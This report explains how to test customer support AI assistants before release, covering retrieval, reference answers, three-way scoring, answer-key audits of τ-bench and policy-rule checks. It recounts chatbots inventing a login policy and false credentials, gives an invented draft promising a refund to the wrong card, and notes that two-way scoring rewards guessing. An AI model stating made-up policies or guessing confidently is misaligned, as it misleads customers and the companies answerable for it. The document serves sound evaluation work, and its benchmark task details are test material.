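# Testing customer support AI assistants before release: reference answers, graders, consistency and harmful errors

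## What is tested, and what a wrong reply can cost

A customer support AI assistant is software that writes replies to customers' messages, usually with a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies use these assistants to answer questions about orders, prices and returns, and some let them issue refunds. Testing before release means running the assistant on a set of messages and grading its replies before any customer depends on it. In this report, "draft" means any reply the assistant writes, whether a member of staff reads it first or it goes straight to the customer.

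### How an assistant produces a draft

Before the model writes a reply, ordinary software searches the company's help pages and policies for passages relevant to the customer's message, and checks the customer's account for what they ordered, when it arrived and how they paid. The search often uses a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software turns the message into such a list too and retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to it. It then gives the model the message, the passages, the account data and the company's standing instructions (the prompt). The model generates the reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is after all the preceding text. Another program may then check the finished reply and block certain words.

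Some assistants also take actions. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists refund processing among the uses of AI agents in its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) mentions payments and a stored memory of past interactions. Such an assistant can give an accurate reply but refund the wrong amount.

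Any of these parts can fail. The search may return last year's policy, the account lookup may miss a delivery date, or the model may write something that none of the passages support. A test therefore has to cover the whole system, not only the model. A May 2026 judgment from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, published by the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes a real case. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells beauty treatments and had a chatbot on its website. By the company's account, a contractor had built the chatbot on a vector database of the company's own web pages and FAQs. Nothing in those texts described the firm's two managing directors, both doctors, as medical specialists, yet the chatbot's replies did. One possible cause is that the website had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the firm, so the model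 had related text but no passage with the true answer. Proofreading the help pages would not have revealed the error.

Who reads a draft before the customer does changes what a test must show. Where staff check every draft, a harmful one does damage only if the checker misses it. If a share *h* of drafts is harmful and staff stop a share *c* of those, the share that gets through is

*h* × (1 − *c*).

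If *h* is 2% and *c* is 80%, both invented figures, the result is 0.4%, or 4 drafts in every 1,000. The company then has to measure both the assistant and its own staff. It should measure the staff under working conditions, because someone who has just approved fifty good drafts may well read the next one less closely than a tester would. It also needs to know whether the drafts save time, since a draft that staff have to rewrite wastes time even if it harms nobody.

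Where replies go out directly, *c* is zero and the test has to show that *h* is low enough to accept. Abstentions (drafts that say the assistant cannot answer or that hand the case to a person) also matter more here, since they may be the only way a person gets involved before the reply goes out. Some companies start with checked drafts and move to direct replies in stages. The CMA asks for a human in the loop who actively checks the agent's decisions, but its worked examples describe someone reviewing exchanges regularly, which can find a recurring fault but does not stop the first bad reply.

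### Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). This was false, and the reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for about 795 and 845 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

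Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Anyone grading draft replies can apply the same reasoning and count a wrong statement as an error even when the reply links to the correct policy. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.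 The award was small, but it was for one reply to one customer, and a chatbot may give the same reply to everyone who asks.

In April 2025 "Sam", an AI system that answered support emails for the programming tool Cursor, told users about a login policy that did not exist. Users had complained that the software, made by the start-up Anysphere, logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam's email to those who wrote to support explained the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy. eWeek quoted the email as saying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions but gave no number. The cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company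 was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The two errors call for different test messages. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a written rule, so a tester who compared the reply with the rule would have seen the error. Cursor had no rule on the subject, so a test would have exposed its error only if it included questions to which the company had no written answer, where the right draft is an abstention.

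Courts have since mostly treated a chatbot's statements as those of the company that runs it. The Hamm court did so in Aesthetify's case, and held that the firm could reasonably have prevented the false replies before the chatbot first went live. It allowed an appeal, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the case was still on appeal in June 2026 and that no similar decision had been found in the United States. German courts have ruled similarly on AI answers in web search, in a Munich judgment of May, LG München I (2026), and in an Aachen injunction that Schebitz (2026) reported in October in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*. In China, however, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in January 2026 that a developer was not bound by its chatbot's promise to pay compensation if its information was wrong, as Sixth Tone reported. The chatbot had invented a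 university campus, but the user was asking about a university, not the developer's own business. A shop whose assistant misstates the shop's own returns policy is much closer to Air Canada's position. In the UK, the shop would also have to consider the CMA's guidance, which makes a business responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee and tells it to use test results to improve the agent before deployment. The guidance also mentions fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law.

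### An invented shop

An imaginary online shop has three rules for goods that a customer no longer wants. Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. They may not return software once they have opened it. The shop pays refunds only to the card used for the order. (The example leaves aside faulty goods, which come under the customer's statutory rights.) All three are policy rules, which the draft must obey whatever the customer asks for.

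On 24 March a customer writes that a pair of headphones and a photo-editing program arrived on 3 March. The headphones are still sealed. The program is open, and the customer doesn't like it. The customer asks to return both and to have the refund put on a sister's card, because the customer owes her money. The account data confirm the delivery date and show €80 for the headphones and €60 for the program, paid with the customer's own card. Thirty days from 3 March is 2 April. Here are three drafts the assistant might write.

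| Draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Good | You can return the headphones until 2 April, and we will refund the €80 to the card you paid with. We can't refund to a different card. We also can't take back the program, because you have opened it. |
| Wrong | You can return the headphones until 2 April, and we will refund the €80 to the card you paid with. We can't refund to a different card. We also can't take back the program, because we never accept returns of software. |
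| Harmful | No problem! Send both items back by 2 April and we will refund the full €140 to your sister's card. |

The wrong draft misstates a rule, since the shop does take back unopened software. This customer loses no money by it, because an opened program can't be returned under either version of the rule. The harmful draft promises €60 that the shop doesn't owe, for a program it may not be able to sell again, and offers to send the money to a card that wasn't used for the order. A thief who had got into someone's account would also ask for a refund to a different card. Staff have a fair chance of noticing the problem if they check the drafts, but if the assistant can issue refunds by itself, the money may be gone before anybody reads the exchange.

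### Four questions for a test

The test has to establish whether the assistant's draft is correct, follows the rules and stays the same each time, and how often it would do harm. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another more easily than one might expect.

A draft could correctly accept the headphones, correctly refuse the program, and then agree to pay the sister. Everything in it about returns would be true, but it would still break the rule on cards. A draft can also apply a rule correctly to a wrong fact. Suppose the account lookup wrongly returns 13 March as the delivery date, and the draft applies the 30-day rule and gives the customer until 12 April. A customer who relies on that and posts the headphones on 10 April is eight days late.

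Consistency needs its own test because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce different drafts, and because customers word the same question differently. On one day, Aesthetify's chatbot received three plainly worded questions about whether the two directors were specialists. It said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. The directors held none of these titles, and the last two do not exist. All three replies were false, but with another question, one wording might have produced a true reply, and a tester who tried only that wording would have passed the chatbot. Consistency alone is weak evidence that replies are correct, because an assistant could give every customer the same false answer, such as Cursor's login policy.

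An error count doesn't show how much harm the errors would do. Two assistants might each get 5 drafts in 100 wrong, one by giving bad reasons for correct decisions and the other by sending refunds to strangers' cards. The shop could tolerate the first kind of error for a while, but not the second. It therefore has to decide in advance which losses, to itself or to the customer, count as harm, and estimate how often drafts would cause them. Even one harmful reply in 1,000 means ten a month for a shop that answers 10,000 messages a month.

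Somebody at the company will probably have tried the assistant on a dozen messages before any formal test, and come away impressed by how well it writes. That impression is weak evidence on all four questions. As TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains, a language model assembles text from learned probabilities of word sequences, with no check on the facts, so the grammar is generally sound whether or not the content is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a figure on how little one learns from that:

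odds that a fluent draft is right = odds that any draft is right × (share of right drafts that are fluent ÷ share of wrong drafts that are fluent).

Suppose 90% of the invented shop's drafts are right, and that 99% of the right drafts and 98% of the wrong ones read smoothly. If a draft reads smoothly, the odds that it is right rise from 9:1 to about 9.09:1, and the probability rises from 90% to 90.1%. Smooth writing may be better evidence when the writer is a human employee, since someone who can explain a returns policy clearly has usually read it.

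A well-written draft can still pay the wrong card, and one good draft is weak evidence that the next will be good. Good writing may even make a wrong reply more harmful, because customers act on replies they believe. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel. The Hamm court found that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines err less than people do. It rejected Aesthetify's argument that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. Staff who check drafts can place the same trust in them, so they need to see the policy and the customer's order as well as the text.

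## Choosing test cases and writing reference answers

A test case is a customer message together with the account data and documents the assistant would have when replying to it. Its reference answer is the reply the company has agreed is correct. A grader, which can be a person, code or a language model, marks the assistant's reply against the reference answer. Too many easy messages make an assistant look better than it is, and a wrong reference answer causes the grader to fail a good reply.

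### Drawing and weighting the cases

A company's past customer messages are the best source of test cases, because customers write things that testers would not think of. They ask about two orders at once, leave out the order number, or call a product by the wrong name. Removing these flaws from the test cases would leave out part of the assistant's task. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system in which a language model decides whether a string in a program is a real password or key. If a nearby string had a more suspicious name, the model could explain that string instead. GitHub's engineers noticed this because their test data still contained such nearby strings.

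Before the messages leave the support team, someone has to remove the personal data, preferably by replacing it with invented details rather than blanking it out. An invented name or order number has to match in the message and the account data, or the account lookup will fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant. All the dates in a case should move by the same number of days, so that a customer who wrote 21 days after delivery still does. Each case also needs a fixed date to serve as "today". Otherwise, a March delivery will pass the shop's 30-day returns limit in April, and the right answer to the customer's message will change.

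Next, the team sorts the messages by topic and by how much harm an error would do. Topics where errors do serious harm are often rare. Suppose only 1% of messages to the invented shop ask for a refund to a different card. A random sample of 400 messages would contain about four of these requests. If the assistant got three of the four right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on them would run from 19% to 99%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The shop therefore draws 100 messages from each of four groups, going back over a year to find enough requests for a refund to a different card. The results below are invented.

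| Group | Share of all messages | Test cases | Right | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status and delivery | 70% | 100 | 96 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary returns | 24% | 100 | 90 | 0.96 |
| Returns of software | 5% | 100 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Refund to a different card | 1% | 100 | 70 | 0.04 |

Counting the right drafts gives 336 out of 400, or 84%. That is too low as an estimate for the shop's real messages, because card requests make up a quarter of the test and a hundredth of the traffic. To correct for this, the shop multiplies each group's success rate by the group's share of all messages and adds up the results:

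0.70 × 0.96 + 0.24 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.935, or 93.5%.

Weighting individual cases gives the same result. Each case's weight is its group's share of all messages divided by that group's share of the test. A question about order status therefore has a weight of 70% ÷ 25% = 2.8.

Equal groups make the overall figure somewhat less precise. If *W* is a group's share of messages, *p* its success rate and *n* its number of cases, the standard error of the weighted total is

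√ Σ *W*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*,

which is about 1.6 percentage points here and gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90.4% to 96.6%. A plain random sample of 400 would have given a margin of about 2.4 points instead of 3.1. In return, the shop learns that its success rate on card requests is probably between 60% and 78%. It should report that figure separately, because the total hardly depends on it: an assistant that failed every card request would still score 92.8%. (Putting a limit on very rare harms takes many more cases, and a calculation of its own.)

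Developers should see only part of the set. They will adjust the prompt and the document search until the assistant passes the cases they can see, and some of those adjustments won't help with any other cases. The shop could draw 200 messages per group, give the developers half, and have someone outside the team keep the other half for calculating the score the shop reports. Messages from one customer about one problem belong in the same half, because otherwise the developers will have more or less seen some of the hidden messages.

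The number of test cases needed depends on how they will be used. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, since early changes to an assistant often have effects big enough to show in a small set. A set that size is enough to guide development but too small to give a usable error rate. Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) calls for hundreds of cases per task and describes how to generate them: engineers write a template for a request, and a script fills it with real business data and lists the actions the assistant should take. The shop could use a template to produce return requests made 29, 30 and 31 days after delivery, since it may have few past messages about returns at those times. But a hundred cases from one template are so similar that the shop would learn less from them than from a hundred separate messages.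 GitHub also used synthetic cases to fill gaps in its real data.

The set also needs cases on both sides of each rule. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot Claude, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A test of only weather questions would have favoured a model that searched for everything. At the shop, a test with only opened software would favour an assistant that refuses all software returns, so the test needs sealed software too.

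Every reference answer should include a date and the version of the rule it is based on. If the shop cut its returns period to 14 days, the answer to a customer who asks to return an item on day 21 would change from yes to no. With the rule's version recorded, the shop can find every affected case and rewrite or remove it the same day. Until it does, the test will fail drafts that follow the new rule and pass drafts that break it.

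### Three forms of reference answer

On 10 May a customer writes to the invented shop: "I bought your photo editor but my laptop's too old to run it. Haven't opened the box. Can I still send it back?" The account data show that the photo editor arrived on 15 April and that the customer paid €60 with their own card. The shop could write the reference answer in any of these forms.

| Form | Reference answer for this message |
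|---|---|
| Full model reply | Yes, you can return the program as long as it stays sealed. Please send it back by 15 May, and we will refund the €60 to the card you paid with. |
| List of points | Required: accepts the return; gives 15 May as the last day; warns that the program must stay sealed. Forbidden: says the shop never takes back software; offers a refund to another card; promises more than €60. |
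| Source passage alone | Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. They may not return software once they have opened it. The shop pays refunds only to the card used for the order. |

Support staff can write a full reply quickly, and it shows the tone the company wants, but it doesn't show which details matter. A draft that omits the €60 is probably fine, while one that omits the date could make the customer lose the refund, and a grader can't tell this from the reference reply alone. Some graders also mark answers down for including correct information that the reference answer lacks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that a grader from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, tended to fail answers for this reason when the software company Verint was choosing a new model for an assistant that mainly supports contact-centre staff.

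A list takes longer to write because its writer has to decide what the reply needs, and that decision is most of what makes the list useful. For example, the customer didn't ask about the seal, but would lose €60 if they opened the box for a quick look before posting it. With the warning about the seal on the list, graders don't have to decide case by case whether it matters. Lists often miss errors that nobody foresaw, since a draft could satisfy all six points and still invent a €5 restocking fee.

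A grader with the source passage can catch the invented fee, since nothing in the shop's rules supports it, and the passage takes no effort to write. But the grader then has to count 30 days from 15 April and work out what this customer needs to know. If the passage is out of date, the grader will also pass drafts that repeat the old rule.

Casey and colleagues have some evidence that giving a model grader (a language model instructed to mark answers) the source text helps it catch wrong answers. They compared two model graders with human marks. One checked for contradictions with the reference answer. The other also had the source text and was instructed to give it priority over the reference answer. On questions about customer-service documents, the grader without the source text passed an estimated 50% of wrong answers, and the grader with it passed 38%. On HotpotQA, a public question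 set, the figures were 30% and 10%. These estimates rest on about fifteen wrong answers from the customer-service set and eight from HotpotQA. The two graders' instructions also differed in other ways, so the source text may not explain the whole gap.

For most cases, the best reference answer is probably a list of points with the source passage attached. Full replies are useful for checking the test. Anthropic advises keeping a known good solution to each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work. If the shop's full reference reply fails, either the case or the grader is faulty.

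### Checking past staff replies

A company with years of answered messages can use its staff's replies as reference answers, but staff can be wrong more often than their employer thinks. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, a report by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes 167 calls in which auditors asked the tax agency general questions between February and May 2025. Staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. Their answers were complete 33% of the time on benefits and 31% on business taxes. Staff had little incentive to do better, because accuracy made up less than 9% of their performance score.

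Hogan (2025), in an opening statement on *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, told a parliamentary committee that staff were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, judging by a sample of recorded conversations. Many messages to a shop are of this kind, and tax law is harder than a returns policy, so the shop's staff very likely do better than 17%, though the shop would have to check to find out how much better.

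A reply that was right at the time can still make a bad reference answer. It may follow a rule that the shop has since changed, or record a favour, such as a manager letting a regular customer return something on day 35. If that reply goes into the test unchecked, the test will reward drafts that promise everyone 35 days.

The status of an old case isn't a reliable guide either. GitHub found that a dismissed security alert was not necessarily false, because the developer might have replaced the password, accepted the risk, or needed to clear the alert to get on with work. Similarly, the customer may have given up on a support case marked "solved". A past reply can be a first draft of a reference answer, but someone who knows the policy has to check it against the rules in force on the date of the case.

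### Abstentions and three-way scoring

Some test cases should be questions with no answer for the assistant to find. Cursor's assistant made up a login policy in reply to such a question. Suppose a customer asks the example shop to match a competitor's price, and the shop has no rule on price matching. According to the reference answer, the draft must refer the question to staff and must not state any price-matching policy, whether generous or strict.

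Questions that staff had to refer to a manager are a natural source of test cases whose answers are missing from the source text. A tester can also make such cases by removing the passage that contains the answer. Similarly, when tuning a prompt, Casey and colleagues gave half of the examples a source text from a different question and set the right answer for those examples to "I don't know". With real questions, someone has to confirm that the answer is missing. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems that answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports, documented a search for each of its ten unanswerable questions.

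Most of the shop's cases have an answer, and on these a draft can be right, wrong or an abstention. Here are invented results for two assistants on the same 100 answerable cases.

| Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85 | 85 |
| Abstained | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong | 2 | 15 |

A score that counts only correct drafts gives both assistants 85%. But Assistant A leaves 13 customers waiting for a member of staff and misinforms two, while Assistant B misinforms 15. Most companies would much prefer A if replies go straight to customers.

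A two-way score also encourages developers to build B. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details.

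Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t*, give 0 points for an abstention, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an assistant has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the assistant scores highest by answering only when its confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so Assistant A scores 85 − 2 × 9 = 67 and Assistant B scores 85 − 15 × 9 = −50.

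Kalai and colleagues would like the penalty to reflect real harm, but think this impractical for general tests because harm depends on the application and its users. A company testing one assistant for one job can at least estimate the harm. If a right reply saves the shop €2 compared with passing the message to staff, and a wrong one costs it €18 more than passing the message on, the penalty is 18 ÷ 2 = 9, which corresponds to *t* = 0.9. Other ways of combining the outcomes can penalise errors much less. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a public test of factual knowledge, uses the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. By that measure Assistant A gets 90.9% and Assistant B gets 85%, which seems a small gap given that B misinformed thirteen more customers. It is safest to publish all three counts next to any combined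 score.

Three outcomes are still a simplification, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and the shop has to grade harm separately. Some drafts also both abstain and answer. Khoeurn and colleagues coded a response as a hedge if it admitted the evidence was missing but then offered something related or speculative anyway. Their own system, MARO, often hedged on the unanswerable questions. A simpler system refused them, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable questions. Although there were only ten unanswerable questions, this example shows why a test should count abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable cases.

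The shop may mean "We have no rule on price matching, but we can usually do it" as a hedge, but a customer would take it as a promise. The marking guidelines should therefore treat a hedged reply as an answer and grade it by what a customer would think the shop had promised.

Counting abstentions is easier if the assistant labels them. Verint's assistant sets a flag when it cannot answer, so software can count abstentions without interpreting the text. One automatically tuned prompt raised abstentions from 2.1% to 7.5% on the customer-service questions, and the estimated share of correct answers rose by about 8 percentage points. The same prompt raised abstentions from 4.0% to 7.5% on HotpotQA, with no measurable gain in correctness.

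### Disagreements about what is correct

People disagree about whether an answer is right even when they have the source text. Three Verint developers separately marked a series of answers, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

One question was how long a bank should take to respond after a customer reports a problem with a cash withdrawal. According to the source text, the customer should receive a provisional credit within 10 days, and the bank has 45 days to investigate, after which it may take the money back. The answer included only the 10-day period. One developer marked it correct and two marked it incomplete. After discussion, they agreed it was correct because the customer had not directly asked about the investigation.

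That ruling is debatable. "Respond" could easily mean "decide", and a customer who hears only about the 10 days may spend money that the bank later takes back. A company more worried about harm might have ruled the other way. Either rule would allow consistent marking if everyone knows it.

Another question asked which benefits a person could get after voluntary redundancy. The source text named four, and the answer left one out. Two developers marked it correct and the third marked it incomplete. The developers first tried counting an omission as an error only if it would cause the user a problem. A missing requirement would count, but not one missing option among many. This rule produced too many doubtful cases because the markers had to guess what would happen to each user. They replaced it with a stricter rule that if the question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is incorrect.

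The instructions that Casey and colleagues publish for their model grader still use the looser standard, which lets an answer pass if it gives one of several options that would each help the user. A human marker could therefore fail an answer that omits one benefit while the model grader passes it, even though both are following their instructions. When a team changes its marking guidelines, it also has to update the grader's instructions and mark the earlier answers again.

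Sometimes one of the markers is mistaken. In one case, a woman with a pensioner husband asked whether a cap on benefits affected her, and the assistant answered no. The source text said that the cap may apply if one member of a couple is under pension age. One developer misread it and marked the answer correct.

At the shop, two people who know the policy should mark a first batch of drafts without seeing each other's marks. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Where the two markers differ, the shop decides who is right and writes the decision into the guidelines with the draft as an example. A rule might read: "A false reason makes a draft wrong even if the decision is right." Under that rule, the draft that correctly refused to take back an opened program but claimed that the shop never takes back software is wrong.

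### Errors in the answer key

Agreed rules don't prevent mistakes in individual reference answers, and even widely used public tests contain many. In one such test, τ-bench, an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer and can change bookings and orders. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Examples in Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* include answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, ambiguous requests, and requests that are impossible because their dates have passed.

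In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task in the airline and retail parts and published a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified. In two of the original tasks, for example, an agent that followed the policy would fail. In the retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item for the cheapest version. The policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, but the answer key had the agent exchange the item for an identical one. In the corrected key, the agent exchanges it for the cheaper version. In the airline task, a customer complained about a delayed flight, and the key had the agent issue a $150 certificate. The policy allows this only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and the customer wanted neither, so the agent should have looked up the details and issued nothing.

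Other keys were too narrow. One accepted "no longer needed" as the reason for cancelling an order but not "ordered by mistake", although the policy allowed both. Several required the agent to make two independent changes in a particular order.

Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks. They also found that 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards the customer meant. They estimate that faults in the tests had limited scores to about 70% in the airline part and 92% in the retail part. They ran three models from 2025 on both the original and corrected tests and averaged the results of three runs.

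| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The corrections also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5 went from last to first of the three in the airline part, so a company choosing a model by the original test would have ranked the best one last. The corrected set also includes fuller instructions, which probably account for some of the change. Princeton University dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, and the best accuracy of any agent rose from 58.8% to 83.1%. It is less clear that removing the faults caused this rise, because the dropped tasks may also have been harder.

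An audit can introduce new doubtful answers. In one airline task, a customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the corrected key, the agent looks up the booking and then cancels it without confirming that anyone gave the approval, which many support managers would call a mistake.

A company can find many of the faults in its own key by running several models on it, preferably from different developers:

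1. Review every case that all the models fail. Anthropic regards a task that a leading model never passes in many attempts as more likely broken than too hard.
2. Review every case where the models agree with one another and disagree with the key. Suppose the shop's key refuses the return of a sealed program because its author copied an old staff reply, and all the models accept the return. The models are probably right.
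3. Show the reviewer both answers without saying which is the key, along with the rule and the account data, and ask which is right. The answer may be both, in which case the key is too narrow.
4. Correct the key, record the date and the reason, and mark all earlier results again with the new key.

For the cases that developers must not see, the reviewer has to come from outside their team.

A surprising answer sometimes exposes a fault in the policy. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the one in the answer key. A company would have to decide whether to accept that answer or close the loophole. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. One fault in the test was a grader that rejected "96.12" because the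 expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score rose to 95%.

Reviewing only failures biases the score upward, because every correction turns a failure into a pass. It also misses drafts that passed because they repeat a mistake in the answer key. The shop should also review a random sample of passed cases, perhaps 50 out of 400. If three of the 50 should have failed, about 6% of all passes are probably wrong.

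## Checking replies and actions against policy rules

A policy rule applies to every case the assistant handles, unlike a reference answer, which applies to one test case. The company can therefore write a check for each rule once and run it on all the drafts. If the assistant can issue refunds or change orders, the company also has to check those actions.

### From a written policy to single checks

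Policies usually come as prose, with several rules to a paragraph. The first step is to split them into single rules, so that a draft can be checked against each one separately. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which describes how to generate difficult test cases for AI agents, words each rule as "WHEN X situation, agent MUST/MUST NOT do Y". In this form, the invented shop's card rule would read: when the assistant pays or promises a refund, the money must go to the card used for the order. The paper's examples of bad checks include "Agent follows policies", which leaves the grader to work out which policies.

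Each rule then needs its conditions and exceptions. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) gives an example from the handbook of the software company GitLab, a rule for customers who turn down the usual trial and ask for a separate evaluation agreement. The rule's record has an ID, a severity, two conditions that must both hold, and a decision to require prior approval. If the case file contains a particular document, the decision changes to "approve".

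It matters how the conditions combine. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a customer service policy into yes/no questions about each action an agent proposes, then joins the questions with "and" and "or". The policy allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, so a checklist that required four yeses would forbid most of the permitted cancellations. The shop could make the same mistake by asking whether the item is in time, whether it is something other than software, and whether it is unopened. That list would reject sealed software and opened headphones, and the shop takes back both. The correct expression is

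return allowed = within 30 days and (not software or unopened).

Code can check a rule when the facts are in structured data, but a model grader or a person has to check rules that depend on what a reply means. An assistant acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, such as "refund €80 to this card". Code can compare the card in the tool call with the card on the order, but it can't reliably tell whether "we'll get that money to your sister" in a draft reply is a promise. Many rules need both kinds of check. In *Think Before You Act*, code calculates elapsed time, totals and the value an action should have, and passes the results to the reviewer. Similarly, the shop's code could calculate that the last day for a return is 2 April, and the model grader would only have to find the date in the draft.

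For each rule, the shop writes a request that the rule allows, one that it forbids and one on the boundary.

| Rule | Grader | Allowed | Forbidden | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days of delivery | Code for the dates, model grader for the wording | Headphones arrived on 3 March; customer writes on 24 March | Same headphones; customer writes on 10 April | Customer writes on 2 April, the thirtieth day |
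| No returns of opened software | Model grader, since only the message says whether the box is open | Photo editor still sealed | Photo editor installed | Customer has opened the parcel but not the program's own seal |
| Refunds only to the card used for the order | Code for the refund, model grader for promises | Refund to that card | Refund to a sister's card | The bank has replaced the card, and the new one has a different number |

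Boundary cases test the policy as well as the assistant. On 2 April the draft should accept the return and tell the customer to post the headphones that day. The rule doesn't cover the replaced card, so until the shop decides what to do, the draft should abstain and pass the customer to staff.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, suggests other situations to include. In 71 of its 132 customer service cases, the agent must approve or refuse by rule. In 34 it must pass the case on, in 12 the customer misremembers a fact, in 10 the agent must check the customer's identity first, and in 5 the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. The shop could write a case in which the customer insists that the headphones arrived on 13 March when the account shows 3 March.

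Some rules set the order of steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lists 29 requirements in the telecoms policy of τ²-bench, and seven of them are about order. For an overdue bill, the agent must confirm that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request, wait for the customer to accept before taking payment, and then verify that the bill's status has changed to paid. A check that runs only before the payment can't enforce the last step, so the grader needs a record of the whole conversation, including the tool calls.

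The grader also needs the data as they were at each step. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes a test that replays an agent's actions on a fresh copy of the data and applies each rule at the moment of the action. At the shop, a grader that sees only an order's final status, "refunded", can't tell whether the item was eligible when the assistant issued the refund.

Checks written in code can be wrong too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) applied seven rules about completed actions to 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations. An independent rewrite of the checks from the policy text showed that the original code had matched actions to results by ID, although most of the records used the same ID more than once, so some completed actions were paired with unrelated results. The shop can have a second person write each check without seeing the first version, then compare the two. It should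 also try the checks on drafts with known faults. For example, the harmful draft to the customer with the sister should pass the 30-day check and fail the other two.

### The τ-bench design

τ-bench tests an assistant's words and actions together. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, give the agent a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The retail part has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with seven tools that change the data and eight that don't. A second language model plays the customer from private instructions that the agent can't see. The customer, in turn, can't see the agent's tool calls. Each of the 115 retail tasks has an answer key, which lists the changes the agent should make to the database and any facts it must tell the customer.

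In one task, customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent should therefore process the bottle's return with a refund to her credit card, make no other change, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its replies.

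The score for a conversation, called the reward, is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output).

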